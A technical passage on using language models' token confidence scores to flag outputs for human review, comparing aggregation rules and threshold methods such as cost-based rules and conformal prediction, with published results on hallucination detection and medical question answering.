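A single narrow gap barely changes the mean gap of a long text. The minimum gap causes more false alarms as the text gets longer, because every additional token is another chance of a harmless near-tie. If 1% of correct tokens fall below the threshold, independently of one another, a correct answer of 20 tokens has an 18% chance of a false alarm, and one of 200 tokens has an 87% chance.

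Quantiles and windows lie between these extremes. A 10% quantile ignores the lowest few values in a long text, even if they are next to each other. A window takes into account whether low values are next to each other, but its length is another setting to choose.

Factual spans come closest to what a reviewer wants to know. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) notes that the distribution over whole answers is often too coarse for judging correctness, while a single token is too fine to carry a meaning. Claim-level methods therefore split the output into claims and score each one separately. Claim-conditioned probability, for example, combines the token scores within each claim. If the splitter misses a claim, any error in it gets no score.

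### Drops from a fixed level and from a running average

Some monitors look for a drop in confidence instead of a low overall score. The simpler definition of a drop flags token $t$ if $m_t < c$, where $c$ is a fixed level. This is the minimum rule applied as the text is generated, since a passage contains a flagged token exactly when its minimum $m_t$ is below $c$.

The relative version compares each gap with a running average of the gaps before it:

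```
average = gap of the first token
for each later token:
    drop = average - gap of this token
    if drop > d:
        flag this token
    average = (1 - a) * average + a * (gap of this token)
```

The setting `d` is the smallest drop that counts, and `a` controls how quickly older tokens lose weight in the average. With `a` at 0.2, the average reflects roughly the last five tokens. The program compares each gap with the average before updating it, because otherwise a low gap would pull down the average it is compared with. A flagged token still lowers the average for the tokens after it, so a second error right after the first is harder to catch. Leaving flagged tokens out of the update avoids this.

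A running average helps when the gaps are smaller than usual throughout a text. If the gaps in casual prose all lie between 0.25 and 0.35, a fixed level of 0.40 flags every token and the relative rule flags none. The relative rule fails when the gaps shrink slowly. If the gap shrinks by 0.01 per token from 0.80 to 0.10, the average with `a` at 0.2 never exceeds the gap by more than 0.05, and no sensible value of `d` raises a flag.

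Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, also tries CUSUM, a standard test for a sustained drop in a noisy signal. It keeps a running total

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} - z_t - \kappa)$$

where $z_t$ is the token's confidence relative to a baseline, in standard deviations, and $\kappa$ is an allowance for small dips. The total grows while confidence stays low and returns to zero when it recovers, so one synonym leaves little trace but a long uncertain stretch sets off the alarm. CUSUM would catch the slow decline that the running average misses, provided the baseline comes from elsewhere and doesn't follow the text down.

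### A worked sentence

The following sentence and all its numbers are invented. The library opened in 1931, so the year in the sentence is wrong. Choosing "quickly" over "soon" is harmless. To keep it short, the example treats the year as a single token and assumes the model always writes its most likely token.

| Position | Token | Probability | Top-two gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | 0.70 | 0.60 |
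| 2 | town | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 3 | library | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 4 | opened | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 5 | in | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 1937 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 7 | and | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 8 | quickly | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 9 | became | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| 10 | very | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 11 | popular | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 12 | . | 0.94 | 0.90 |

Applied to the gaps, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Flags when | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
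| Mean | below 0.30 | 0.58 | no flag, so the error is a miss |
| Minimum | below 0.25 | 0.05 | flags the sentence because of "quickly" |
| 10% quantile (second lowest of 12) | below 0.25 | 0.20 | flags the sentence |
| Window of three tokens | below 0.35 | 0.30 | flags "1937 and quickly" |
| Factual span (the year) | below 0.25 | 0.20 | flags "1937" |
| Drop below a fixed level | below 0.25 | 0.20 and 0.05 | flags "1937" and "quickly" |
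| Drop from running average, `a` = 0.2 | drop above 0.40 | 0.45 and 0.53 | flags "1937" and "quickly" |

Several rules raise a flag here, but only the factual span rule identifies the error. The minimum points the reviewer to a correct word. The window includes the year only because the synonym happens to be two tokens away. If "quickly" had a gap of 0.65, the lowest window would average 0.50 and the wrong year would not be flagged.

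No cutoff on the gap alone can flag "1937" without also flagging "quickly", because any level that catches 0.20 also catches 0.05. The running average doesn't help either, since the gap drops further at "quickly". It does help to compare each gap with the normal gap for that kind of token. If years normally have a gap of 0.90 and ordinary words 0.55, "1937" falls short by 0.70 and "quickly" by 0.50, so the year ranks first for review. Claim-conditioned probability would separate them more clearly. With "1931" at 0.25 and other years together at 0.15, "1937" scores 0.45 / 0.85 = 0.53, compared with the 0.94 calculated earlier for "quickly".

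### Quantile rules in model cascades

Much of the early work on combining token scores aimed to save money. In a model cascade, a small model answers first, and a rule determines whether the input also goes to a larger, more expensive model. Deciding whether to flag an output for human review is the same problem, with a reviewer in place of the larger model. Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024) compared such rules in *Language Model Cascades* using FLAN-T5, a family of models that is now old and small. They scored each written token by its log probability, not by the gap.

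They found a length bias in both standard rules. Adding up log probabilities penalizes long outputs. Ten tokens at −0.1 each add up to −1, and a hundred add up to −10, although every token has the same probability. Dividing the sum by the length overcorrected in their translation tests and sent too many short outputs to the better model. Length was still a useful signal, since the longest translations often repeated themselves and did need the better model.

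Gupta and colleagues then tried quantiles of the token probabilities. The minimum picked out repetitions and unknown symbols. The 0.8 quantile is low only if most of the output is uncertain, and it tended to pick out short outputs, because the model was least sure of its early tokens. They compared the quality of the cascade's answers, across all possible shares of inputs passed on, with the quality from passing inputs on at random. No quantile worked on every task. The minimum was 13% worse than random on trivia questions but 7% better on questions in Swahili, while the 0.4 quantile was 5% better on trivia and 9% worse on Swahili.

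They trained a small network on the quantiles, the sum and the mean. It was 15% better than random on the trivia questions and 5% better on the Swahili ones, and was the most consistent rule overall. Training it requires examples on which someone has already compared the two models' answers, so it loses the main advantage of the simple rules, which need no such examples. A monitor for human review trained this way would need outputs that people have marked right or wrong.

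A quantile also ignores word order. Later rules account for it by scoring neighbouring tokens together, in spans of two words in one case and about two thousand tokens in another.

### Lowest Span Confidence

The two-word rule comes from Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Lowest Span Confidence*, a paper first released in January 2026 and since revised. It targets hallucinations, fluent statements that are false or have no support in the source material. The score uses the probabilities of the written tokens and not the top-two gap, so it never takes the runner-up into account. In its revised form, the method has five steps:

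1. Run the model once and record the probability of each token it writes.
2. Join the tokens back into words at the spaces, leaving punctuation attached.
3. Average the token probabilities within each word.
4. Average each word's value with that of the next word.
5. Take the lowest pair. Its negative logarithm is the risk score.

In the library sentence, the lowest pair is "and quickly", at (0.75 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.575, which gives a risk of 0.55. The pair "1937 and" is close, at 0.60. The method smooths over isolated odd tokens, but it cannot distinguish a doubtful fact from a doubtful synonym.

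Qiao and colleagues tested it on seven datasets with four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama-2, Qwen2.5, Gemma-2 and Mistral. Four of the datasets (Natural Questions, TriviaQA, SQuAD and CoQA) consist of questions with mostly short answers, and the test used 2,000 questions from each dataset per model. A fifth, HotpotQA, has questions that can require combining several facts. The other two contain longer responses that people had already checked, 899 in RAGTruth and 847 in FELM. The models scored these existing responses, some of which a different model had written.

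The main baselines were perplexity, which ranks responses exactly as the mean log probability does, and the lowest token probability. The table gives AUROC for these and for other span lengths. The short-answer column averages results over the four models and four datasets. An answer counted as correct if its meaning was close enough to that of a reference answer.

| Score | Short answers | RAGTruth | FELM |
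|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Lowest token | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Lowest word | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Lowest pair of words (the method) | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Lowest run of five words | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Lowest sentence | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.58 |

A two-word span is a compromise. On short answers, the single lowest-scoring word works as well or slightly better, and wider spans are less accurate. On RAGTruth's longer responses, the lowest-scoring word is worse than guessing, and the lowest-scoring sentence works best. Almost every long response contains some improbable word, so one low score is weak evidence of an error, but low scores across a whole sentence are still informative. Anyone adapting the method should choose the span length using texts as long as those the monitor will check.

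The type of average matters for the same reason. If one word has a probability of 0.01 and the next has 0.90, their ordinary mean is 0.455 and their geometric mean is 0.095. The ordinary mean can't fall below half the second word's probability, which limits the effect of one strange word. On RAGTruth, switching to the geometric mean reduced the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.38. On short answers, the switch made almost no difference.

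The method also did well against detectors that need more computation on the short-answer sets. Semantic entropy generates several answers to the same question, groups them by meaning and measures how widely they spread. With Llama-2 on SQuAD, Lowest Span Confidence scored 0.84 and semantic entropy 0.75. With Qwen2.5 on Natural Questions, semantic entropy scored slightly higher, at 0.79 to 0.77. Generating one response to each of 100 questions took 11 seconds, while generating seven and comparing their meanings took 56. On FELM, however, the mean entropy of the next-token distribution scored 0.63, so using more than the written token's probability can help on longer texts.

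For a review monitor, the method's weaknesses matter more than its average performance. At a setting that caught 80% of wrong short answers, it raised false alarms on 30% of the correct answers in the shortest quarter and 71% of those in the longest. On RAGTruth, with false alarms held to 10%, it caught 9% of the hallucinations that the model wrote with high confidence and 15% of the others. In 14% of the faulty responses, the pair it selected overlapped a passage that human annotators had marked as wrong, compared with 1% for the lowest token. A reviewer who looked only at the highlighted words would therefore usually miss the marked errors.

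The paper includes one example of an error that the score catches and one that it misses. In the first, a response stated that France opposed Indian involvement in the Vietnam War, when, according to the source passages, India had opposed American involvement. "Opposed Indian" was the lowest pair, and it put the response at the 99.9th percentile of risk, compared with the 39.5th under perplexity. In the second, a response gave unsupported instructions for baking eggs in an oven. The model gave every word a high probability, so both scores ranked the response among the safest 1%.

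The method also depends on spaces between words. Of 443 Japanese responses, 229 counted as a single word under this rule, so there was no lowest pair to choose. Splitting the Japanese text with a word segmenter raised the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.04, but using one on Thai text lowered it by more than 0.10.

### The lowest window in a long reasoning trace

Two words are a tiny part of a reasoning trace, which can run to thousands of tokens. In *Deep Think with Confidence*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) use a much longer window. They object to averaging over a whole trace because many confident tokens can hide a breakdown at one step, and because the average isn't available until the trace is finished. They score each token by the self-certainty described earlier, not the top-two gap.

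At each position, the method averages this score over the latest 2,048 tokens. The lowest of these averages is the trace's score. One variant instead uses the mean of the lowest 10% of these averages, and another uses only the last 2,048 tokens of the trace.

The method is designed for systems that solve the same problem many times and take a vote. It can discard the least confident traces before the vote, or stop a trace while it is still running. To set the stopping threshold, the system first completes 16 traces for each new problem. The strict version uses the confidence level that the top 10% of those traces reach, so it cuts off most later traces. The lenient version uses the level that 90% reach.

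The gains were sometimes large. On problems from the HMMT 2025 mathematics competition, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model got 69.6% right by a plain majority vote over 512 traces. Keeping only the top 10% of traces raised this to 79.5% when they were ranked by their lowest-scoring windows, and to 83.9% when they were ranked by their final tokens. With the larger GPT-OSS-120B on the same problems, the same two filters lowered accuracy from 92.9% to 90.5% and 88.9%, respectively. When the plain vote is already that accurate, discarding 90% of the traces can remove correct ones that were needed for the right answer to win.

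These figures don't measure how often a flag on a single trace would be right. A review monitor also usually has one answer per question, without 16 others to set a threshold from. The window is also too long to detect a small slip such as a single wrong digit, because if one token's score falls by 10, the average over 2,048 tokens falls by only about 0.005. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) reused the same rules with 64-token windows because its problems needed less reasoning.

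*Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) provides some independent support for scoring the end of a trace. It compared the beginnings and ends of the same traces at equal lengths, on two mathematics datasets and one of general knowledge. The ends generally separated correct from incorrect traces better.

The lowest-window rule has performed worse. Mallappa tested it on 8,000 traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 16 for each of 500 mathematics problems, comparing right and wrong traces for the same problem. The rule reached an AUROC of 0.585 on competition problems (MATH500) and 0.625 on school word problems (GSM8K). Ranking the traces from shortest to longest gave 0.715 and 0.636. After Mallappa removed the part of the rule's score that length could explain, its AUROC was 0.486 and 0.520, which is no better than guessing.

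The minimum is again the cause, because a longer trace has more windows and therefore more chances of a low one. Averaging over 2,048 tokens would nearly remove the effect if the scores varied independently, but confidence drifts slowly, and a long average retains slow drift. Mallappa showed this within single traces from the competition problems. As the scored part grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, the lowest window average fell by 0.74, compared with only 0.15 when the same tokens were in random order.

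Fu and colleagues list words such as "Wait", where a model starts to revise its work, among the low-confidence tokens that disrupt reasoning. Mallappa found that confidence did fall sharply at these words, by about one standard deviation, and took some 50 tokens to recover. But the dip had the same shape in correct and incorrect traces. Incorrect traces just contained slightly more of these words, 6.7 per thousand tokens against 5.8 on the competition problems. A single dip therefore doesn't indicate an error, and a monitor would have to count the dips to get a useful signal.

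These results come from one small model, and the larger models that Fu and colleagues used may behave differently. But the mechanism doesn't depend on model size, so anyone using the lowest window should first check how it varies with length. Among correct traces on the competition problems, the lowest window had a rank correlation with length of −0.50, compared with −0.08 for the plain mean. A monitor with a single threshold for all lengths would flag many traces mainly because they are long.

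## Setting the threshold for review

Confidence scores vary with length, model, language, prompt and kind of token, so a gap that signals uncertainty in one system can be routine in another. An operator therefore has to choose the threshold for the specific system in use.

### Why no gap value works everywhere

Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, tested two models of about 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 and the Arabic-focused Jais, on medical exam questions. On the English questions, Qwen assigned its chosen option a probability above 0.99 in 68.9% of cases, and Jais never did. A monitor that flagged answers with a probability of 0.99 or less would therefore send a reviewer all of Jais's answers to the English questions, but less than a third of Qwen's.

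The same value can also go with different error rates. Of the answers to which Qwen gave more than 0.99, 65.6% were right on the English questions and 52.0% on the Arabic ones. (The two sets also differ in subject and difficulty, so language may not be the cause.)

Small changes to the prompt also matter. When Mariya tried several endings for Qwen's prompt, Qwen put all of its next-token probability on the option letters with one ending and only 26% with another. With the second ending, the two most likely tokens may not be answers, in which case the gap between them doesn't measure how strongly Qwen prefers one medical answer over another. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, found that typos and earlier chat messages did little harm to most uncertainty scores. An instruction to answer confidently did more harm, particularly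 to probability-based scores with GPT-4o mini.

Bakman and colleagues also tested whether thresholds carry over from one kind of question to another. They set thresholds on 500 labelled questions to catch a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured the share caught on 1,000 trivia questions. For Llama-3-8B, scored by its mean log probability, the share caught differed from the chosen share by an average of 3 percentage points when the labelled questions were also trivia, and by 10 points when they were school mathematics problems. GPT-4o mini showed no such loss with this score, but with LARS, a score from a small trained model, its average error rose from 5 points to 29. None of the 19 scores in the study was the top-two gap, but nothing suggests that thresholds on the gap would avoid this problem.

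A published cutoff, such as the 71% that a study of programmers used for highlighting, is therefore at best a starting point elsewhere. There are five common ways to set one:

| Rule | What determines the threshold | Needs labelled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed value | a number chosen in advance | no |
| Fixed review rate | how many outputs people can read | no |
| Youden's rule | the best trade-off between errors caught and false alarms | yes |
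| Expected cost | the cost of a review and the cost of a miss | yes |
| Conformal prediction | an error rate that the operator will accept | yes |

### Fixed values and fixed review rates

An operator can flag every gap below a fixed value, such as 0.30, from the first output, but learns only afterwards how many outputs this flags and how many of the flags are right. On Qwen's English answers, a threshold of 0.30 would flag at most 31%, because the other 69% have a top probability above 0.99 and therefore a gap above 0.98. Since 44% of the answers are wrong, this threshold would miss some of the errors.

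With a fixed review rate, the monitor sorts outputs by gap and sends, say, the lowest 10% to a person. If outputs arrive one at a time, the threshold can be the 10% quantile of last week's gaps. Only the order of the gaps matters, so it doesn't matter if one model's gaps cluster near 1 and another's near 0.4. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, suggests capping reviewer-hours instead of the share of outputs. A cap on hours is better when some outputs take much longer to check than others.

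The weakness is that the review rate stays at 10% even if the number of errors doubles. The number of errors caught also depends on the ranking. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) compared several ways to rank answers to financial questions when people could review 10% to 30% of them. For models that tended to commit to wrong answers, a probe of the internal activations caught more errors than any output-based policy at every budget. For Llama-3.1-8B, whose output scores were already informative, the probe only matched them.

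It may also be wrong to always review the least certain output first. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that, under a fixed budget, priority should also depend on how much harm an error would do, what the review costs and whether a reviewer could fix the problem. For example, a slightly doubtful month on a commemorative plaque should be checked before a very doubtful one in a draft that won't be published. In the paper's test at a 20% budget, ranking by all of these factors nearly tied with ranking by error risk on one measure of exposure to wrong answers but did better on another. That advantage depends on the benchmark's assumptions about which types of error a reviewer can act on.

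### Youden's rule

With labelled answers, the operator can try many thresholds and see what each one does. Youden's rule, which comes from medical testing, picks the threshold with the largest value of

$$J = \text{share of errors caught} - \text{share of correct answers flagged}$$

In this invented example, it picks 0.30:

| Flag when the gap is below | Errors caught | Correct answers flagged | $J$ |
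|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 40% | 6% | 0.34 |
| 0.30 | 70% | 20% | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 86% | 46% | 0.40 |

The rule needs no estimate of costs, which makes it popular, but it has a cost ratio built in, as the next rule shows.

The labels can also be a problem. A free-text answer, unlike a multiple-choice one, may be partly right, and researchers often call it correct if its similarity to a reference answer exceeds a cutoff. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, varied that cutoff for GPT-3.5's answers to trivia questions. The negative log probability of the whole answer had the lowest AUROC of the scores they tested when the cutoff was below 0.2 and the highest when it was above 0.8. A threshold tuned on such labels depends on an arbitrary cutoff, so it is better to have people label the answers by the standard the reviewers will use.

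### Expected cost

Suppose an answer has a probability $e$ of being wrong, a review costs $c$, and an error that nobody catches costs $L$. Passing the answer costs $eL$ on average. Reviewing it costs $c$, if the reviewer always finds and fixes the error. Review is cheaper when $c < eL$, that is, when

$$e > \frac{c}{L}$$

If a review costs $2 and an uncaught error costs $40, every answer with more than a 5% chance of being wrong should go to a person.

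This is known as Chow's rule in research on classifiers. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule with a penalty of 1 for an error and $c$ for a rejection, so a prediction is rejected if the top class has a probability of at most $1 - c$. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) applies the same arithmetic to tests for language models. If a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, answering has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only when the chance of being right exceeds $t$. For $t = 0.9$, a wrong answer loses 9 points.

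The assumption about reviewers is a strong one. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) describes Chow's rule as a special case of handing decisions to a second decision-maker, the case in which that second one is always right. Lonkar replaces this assumption with a probability $r$ that an answer is still wrong after review. Reviewing then costs $c + rL$, and the condition becomes

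$$e > r + \frac{c}{L}$$

With $r$ at 3%, the threshold in the example rises from 5% to 8%. If reviewers instead miss 30% of the errors but never introduce new ones, review is worthwhile when $e > c/(0.7L)$, or about 7%. Both kinds of reviewer error raise the threshold, which is a reason to send unreliable reviewers fewer answers, though this may seem backwards to an operator worried about errors.

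The rule needs a calibrated probability of error, and a gap isn't one. Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which are impossible to have in practice, according to *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018). An operator can instead add up the costs of each threshold on labelled data. The table shows these costs for the thresholds from the previous example, with 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and $2 per review.

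| Flag when the gap is below | Reviews | Misses | Total if a miss costs $10 | Total if a miss costs $40 | Total if a miss costs $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no flags | 0 | 50 | $500 | $2,000 | $10,000 |
| 0.10 | 77 | 30 | $454 | $1,354 | $6,154 |
| 0.30 | 225 | 15 | $600 | $1,050 | $3,450 |
| 0.50 | 480 | 7 | $1,030 | $1,240 | $2,360 |
| flag everything | 1,000 | 0 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |

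The cheapest threshold is 0.10 if a miss costs $10 and 0.30 if it costs $40. At $200, it is cheapest to review everything.

Youden's rule and the cost rule agree on 0.30 at $40, and this is no accident. Let $\pi$ be the share of answers that are wrong, $T$ the share of errors caught and $F$ the share of correct answers flagged. The average cost per answer is

$$c\,[\pi T + (1-\pi)F] + L\pi(1-T)$$

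If $c/L = \pi$, this simplifies to $c - c(1-\pi)(T - F)$, which is lowest when $T - F$ is highest. Youden's rule is therefore sure to give the lowest cost when the ratio of review cost to miss cost equals the error rate. At a 5% error rate, a miss would have to cost as much as 20 reviews. The rule is unsuitable when a miss costs much less or much more than that.

In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the company Zefr, tried a cost rule on content moderation, where a model judges whether a post or video breaks a platform's rules. They estimated the cost of a review from reviewers' time and pay, and the cost of a miss from the customers it would drive away. A review cost about 0.64 times as much as a miss, so by Chow's rule, only answers with more than a 64% chance of being wrong would be worth checking.

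They chose each threshold on held-out labelled data to minimize

$$L \times \text{misses} + (c - L) \times \text{errors caught} + c \times \text{false alarms}$$

The middle term subtracts $L$ for each error caught, although the formula already excludes the loss that the review prevented. This counts the benefit twice and favours more review than a plain sum of costs would. On a text dataset with 150 wrong answers, the top-two gap flagged 331 of GPT-4o mini's answers. Each review costs 0.64 times as much as a miss, so the reviews cost as much as 212 misses, and letting all 150 errors through would have been cheaper. Even with the double counting, the paper's formula gives a cost of $132 with the gap and $127 with no review. For GPT-4o, the formula gives a large saving, from $127 to $75, but the 271 reviews still cost as much as 173 misses.

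The choice among simple scores hardly affected AUROC on the text dataset, where the top-two gap, the top probability and the entropy differed by less than 0.01 for each of the seven models. The choice of model mattered much more. With thresholds set by the same procedure, the gap flagged 37% of GPT-4o mini's answers and 8% of Qwen3-14B's. A trained combination of these scores with the model's stated confidence and its reports of missing evidence or unclear policy reduced the number of flagged GPT-4o mini answers from 331 to 148.

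### How the error rate changes the workload

The rarer errors are, the more of the flags are false alarms, as the first section showed. The table works out the whole workload for 1,000 answers and a threshold that catches 70% of errors and flags 20% of correct answers:

| | 5% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 50 | 300 |
| Errors flagged | 35 | 210 |
| Correct answers flagged | 190 | 140 |
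| Total flags | 225 | 350 |
| Share of flags that are real errors | 16% | 60% |
| Errors missed | 15 | 90 |
| Error rate among unflagged answers | 1.9% | 13.8% |

The monitor may seem much better at the 30% error rate, but it misses six times as many errors.

Under the cost rule, if a missed error costs ten times as much as a review, people should review any answer with more than a 10% chance of being wrong. The threshold works in the first column, where flagged answers are wrong 16% of the time and unflagged ones 1.9%. In the second column, even the unflagged answers are wrong 13.8% of the time, so people should review many of those too. A threshold that suits easy questions can therefore flag far too few answers to hard ones, even when it catches the same share of errors in both.

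### Guarantees from conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns labelled examples into a threshold with a statistical guarantee. For multiple-choice questions, it gives a set of options that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect questions with known answers that the model has not trained on.
2. For each, compute 1 minus the probability that the model gave the correct option.
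3. Sort these numbers. With $m$ questions and an accepted error rate of $\alpha$, take the one at position $(m+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, as the cutoff $q$.
4. For a new question, keep every option with a probability of at least $1 - q$.

With 99 questions and $\alpha = 0.10$, the cutoff is the 90th smallest number. Suppose it is 0.70. The set then includes every option with a probability of at least 0.30. If the model gives March 0.47 and May 0.43, the set contains both months, and the monitor can flag the answer because there is more than one option. If the model gives March 0.75, the set contains only March and the answer passes.

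The guarantee holds because, if the new question comes from the same source as the 99 others, its number is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 positions in the combined list. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the correct option. The model's probabilities don't have to be accurate, but the questions must be exchangeable, which means that the new question could have swapped places with any of the old ones without changing the statistics.

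A related method, conformal risk control, can set a threshold on a score such as the gap. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) uses it to limit the chance that an answer is wrong and passes without review. *Conformal Alignment* (2024) instead aims to guarantee that most of the outputs it selects meet a quality standard, and tests this on question answering and radiology reports. The difference matters to people who rely on the outputs. If 100 of 1,000 answers pass and 20 of those are wrong, 2% of all answers are wrong and unreviewed, but 20% of the answers people receive without review are wrong.

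*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* also points out that its guarantee holds on average over the calibration samples an operator might draw. The threshold from any one sample may have a higher risk than the target.

The guarantee is also an average over questions. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) describes how a method can meet a 90% target by covering 96% of a common class and less than 1% of a rare one. Calibrating each class separately raised coverage of the rare class by an average of 62 percentage points across 15 datasets of records such as card payments and hospital admissions. The data were tables, not text, but the same could happen with a review monitor if, say, 2% of its questions are about drug doses. Separate thresholds help only if each group has enough labelled examples.

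### Medical questions in English and Arabic

Mariya's single-author preprint from November 2026 applies several of these methods to the same answers. It covers only multiple-choice questions, 2,816 in English with four options each and 4,927 in Arabic with four to six. Both models ran with their weights compressed to 4-bit precision. Mariya read the next-token probabilities of the option letters, without having the models generate any text, and rescaled them to add up to 1.

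The main score is the gap between the log scores of the two leading options, as the methods section specifies, although the abstract calls it the margin between their probabilities. The results are well suited to a risk-coverage curve. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) defines coverage as the share of inputs that the model answers without abstaining. Selective risk is the average loss on those inputs, which here is the error rate. For a review monitor, coverage is 1 minus the review rate. The curve shows how the risk falls as the monitor passes fewer, more confident answers.

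| | Qwen, English | Qwen, Arabic | Jais, English | Jais, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the log gap | 0.734 | 0.646 | 0.600 | 0.579 |
| AUROC of the top probability | 0.736 | 0.648 | 0.615 | 0.595 |
| Error rate, all answers | 0.439 | 0.570 | 0.631 | 0.692 |
| Error rate, most confident 80% | 0.386 | 0.537 | 0.615 | 0.683 |
| Error rate, most confident 40% | 0.217 | 0.443 | 0.551 | 0.634 |
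| Error rate, most confident 20% | 0.098 | 0.354 | 0.448 | 0.543 |

Passing only the most confident fifth of answers cut Qwen's English error rate from 0.439 to 0.098, but people would have to check the other 80%. With Jais on Arabic questions, even the most confident fifth was wrong more than half the time. If a monitor flagged the least confident fifth of Jais's Arabic answers, about 73% of them would be wrong, compared with 69% of answers picked at random.

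The top probability ranked the answers slightly better than the log gap in all four settings. The advantage, 0.002 for Qwen and about 0.015 for Jais, was too small to matter much, but the study gives no reason to prefer the gap on questions like these.

The area under a risk-coverage curve averages the error rate over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. For the log gap, it was 0.249 for Qwen on English and 0.616 for Jais on Arabic. Random ranking would give roughly the overall error rate, which was 0.439 for Qwen and 0.692 for Jais. Without this baseline, areas from different tasks are hard to interpret because they partly reflect how hard each task is. In the tests by Eusebi and colleagues, for example, the area for the top probability of Llama-3.3-70B was 0.018 on reading comprehension and 0.30 on a summarization task.

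Most of Qwen's probabilities were so close to 1 that they barely differed, and more than a third of the English answers above 0.99 were wrong. The ranking still worked because the log gap separates values that look the same as probabilities. With two options, a log gap of 6 corresponds to a top probability of 0.9975 and one of 12 to 0.999994. The most confident fifth of answers, which had an error rate of 0.098, all had probabilities above 0.99, so a monitor that rounded to two decimals could not have identified them.

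Temperature scaling corrects such overconfidence after the model has been trained. It divides all the log scores by one number, chosen so that the resulting probabilities best fit a set of labelled answers. Mariya fitted this number on half of the questions and tested it on the other half, in 20 random splits. Expected calibration error is the average difference between confidence and accuracy, measured over groups of answers with similar confidence.

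| | Qwen, English | Qwen, Arabic | Jais, English | Jais, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted temperature | 8.7 | 10.9 | 3.4 | 5.7 |
| Calibration error before scaling | 0.388 | 0.487 | 0.244 | 0.308 |
| Calibration error after scaling | 0.068 | 0.035 | 0.042 | 0.042 |

At a temperature of 8.7, probabilities of 99% and 1% for two options become about 63% and 37%. Scaling preserves the ranking by log gap and adds a probability that the cost rule can use. If a miss costs four times as much as a review, an answer should pass only if it is at least 75% likely to be right. In one of the splits, 12% of Qwen's English answers had scaled confidences averaging 0.83, and 92% of them were right. Another 19% averaged 0.75, right at the limit. For Jais on Arabic, 98% of the answers had a scaled confidence near 0.27 or 0.33, so none of those would pass. Jais is well calibrated after scaling mainly because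 its confidence is low on almost every answer.

In all 24 combinations of model, language, target and scaling, the conformal prediction sets contained the right answer at a rate within 0.006 of the target. However, the sets were often too large to be useful. The table shows the sets for a 90% target, after temperature scaling.

| | Qwen, English | Qwen, Arabic | Jais, English | Jais, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
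| Average share of the options in the set | 63% | 78% | 86% | 89% |
| Questions with one option left | 23% | 5% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Questions with every option left | 25% | 40% | 55% | 67% |

Randomly chosen sets would have to include 90% of the options to reach the same target, so Jais's sets on Arabic questions are almost uninformative. If a monitor passed an answer only when its set contained a single option, a person would have to review 77% of Qwen's English answers and nearly all of Jais's.

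The answers that passed would be less reliable than the 90% target suggests, because the target applies to all questions together and not just to those left with one option. When only one option was left, it was right 87% of the time for Qwen in English and 78% in Arabic. Coverage also varied by subject, falling to 0.78 for surgery in Arabic, although that figure comes from only 128 questions. The averages also don't show how much coverage depends on which questions are used for calibration. Mariya resampled the English data and found that a single split could give Qwen a coverage from 0.86 to 0.935.

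Other prompts or larger models could change all of these numbers. Jais's results also depended on how its probabilities were read, because it often put much of its probability on the Arabic spelling of an option letter. Adding the probabilities of the two spellings changed its answer on 35% of the Arabic questions and raised the share of option C answers from 28.5% to 59.6%, though the AUROC barely moved, from 0.592 to 0.579. A monitor for free text would also have to handle near-ties between synonyms, which make gaps hard to interpret and don't occur in exam questions.

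### When to recalibrate

A threshold is specific to the system and inputs that produced its labelled data. Lonkar recommends re-evaluating whenever the inputs or the system version change. For a gap monitor, such changes include a new model, an edited prompt, a different temperature or numerical precision, and a new language or customer group.

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) bounds how far a change in the data can push expected risk above its target, for conformal thresholds on language models' tool calls. If 5% of the traffic changes completely and the rest stays the same, the excess is at most 5 percentage points. After a move to a new model or environment, the excess can be much larger, and the remedy is to recalibrate on labelled examples from the new setting.

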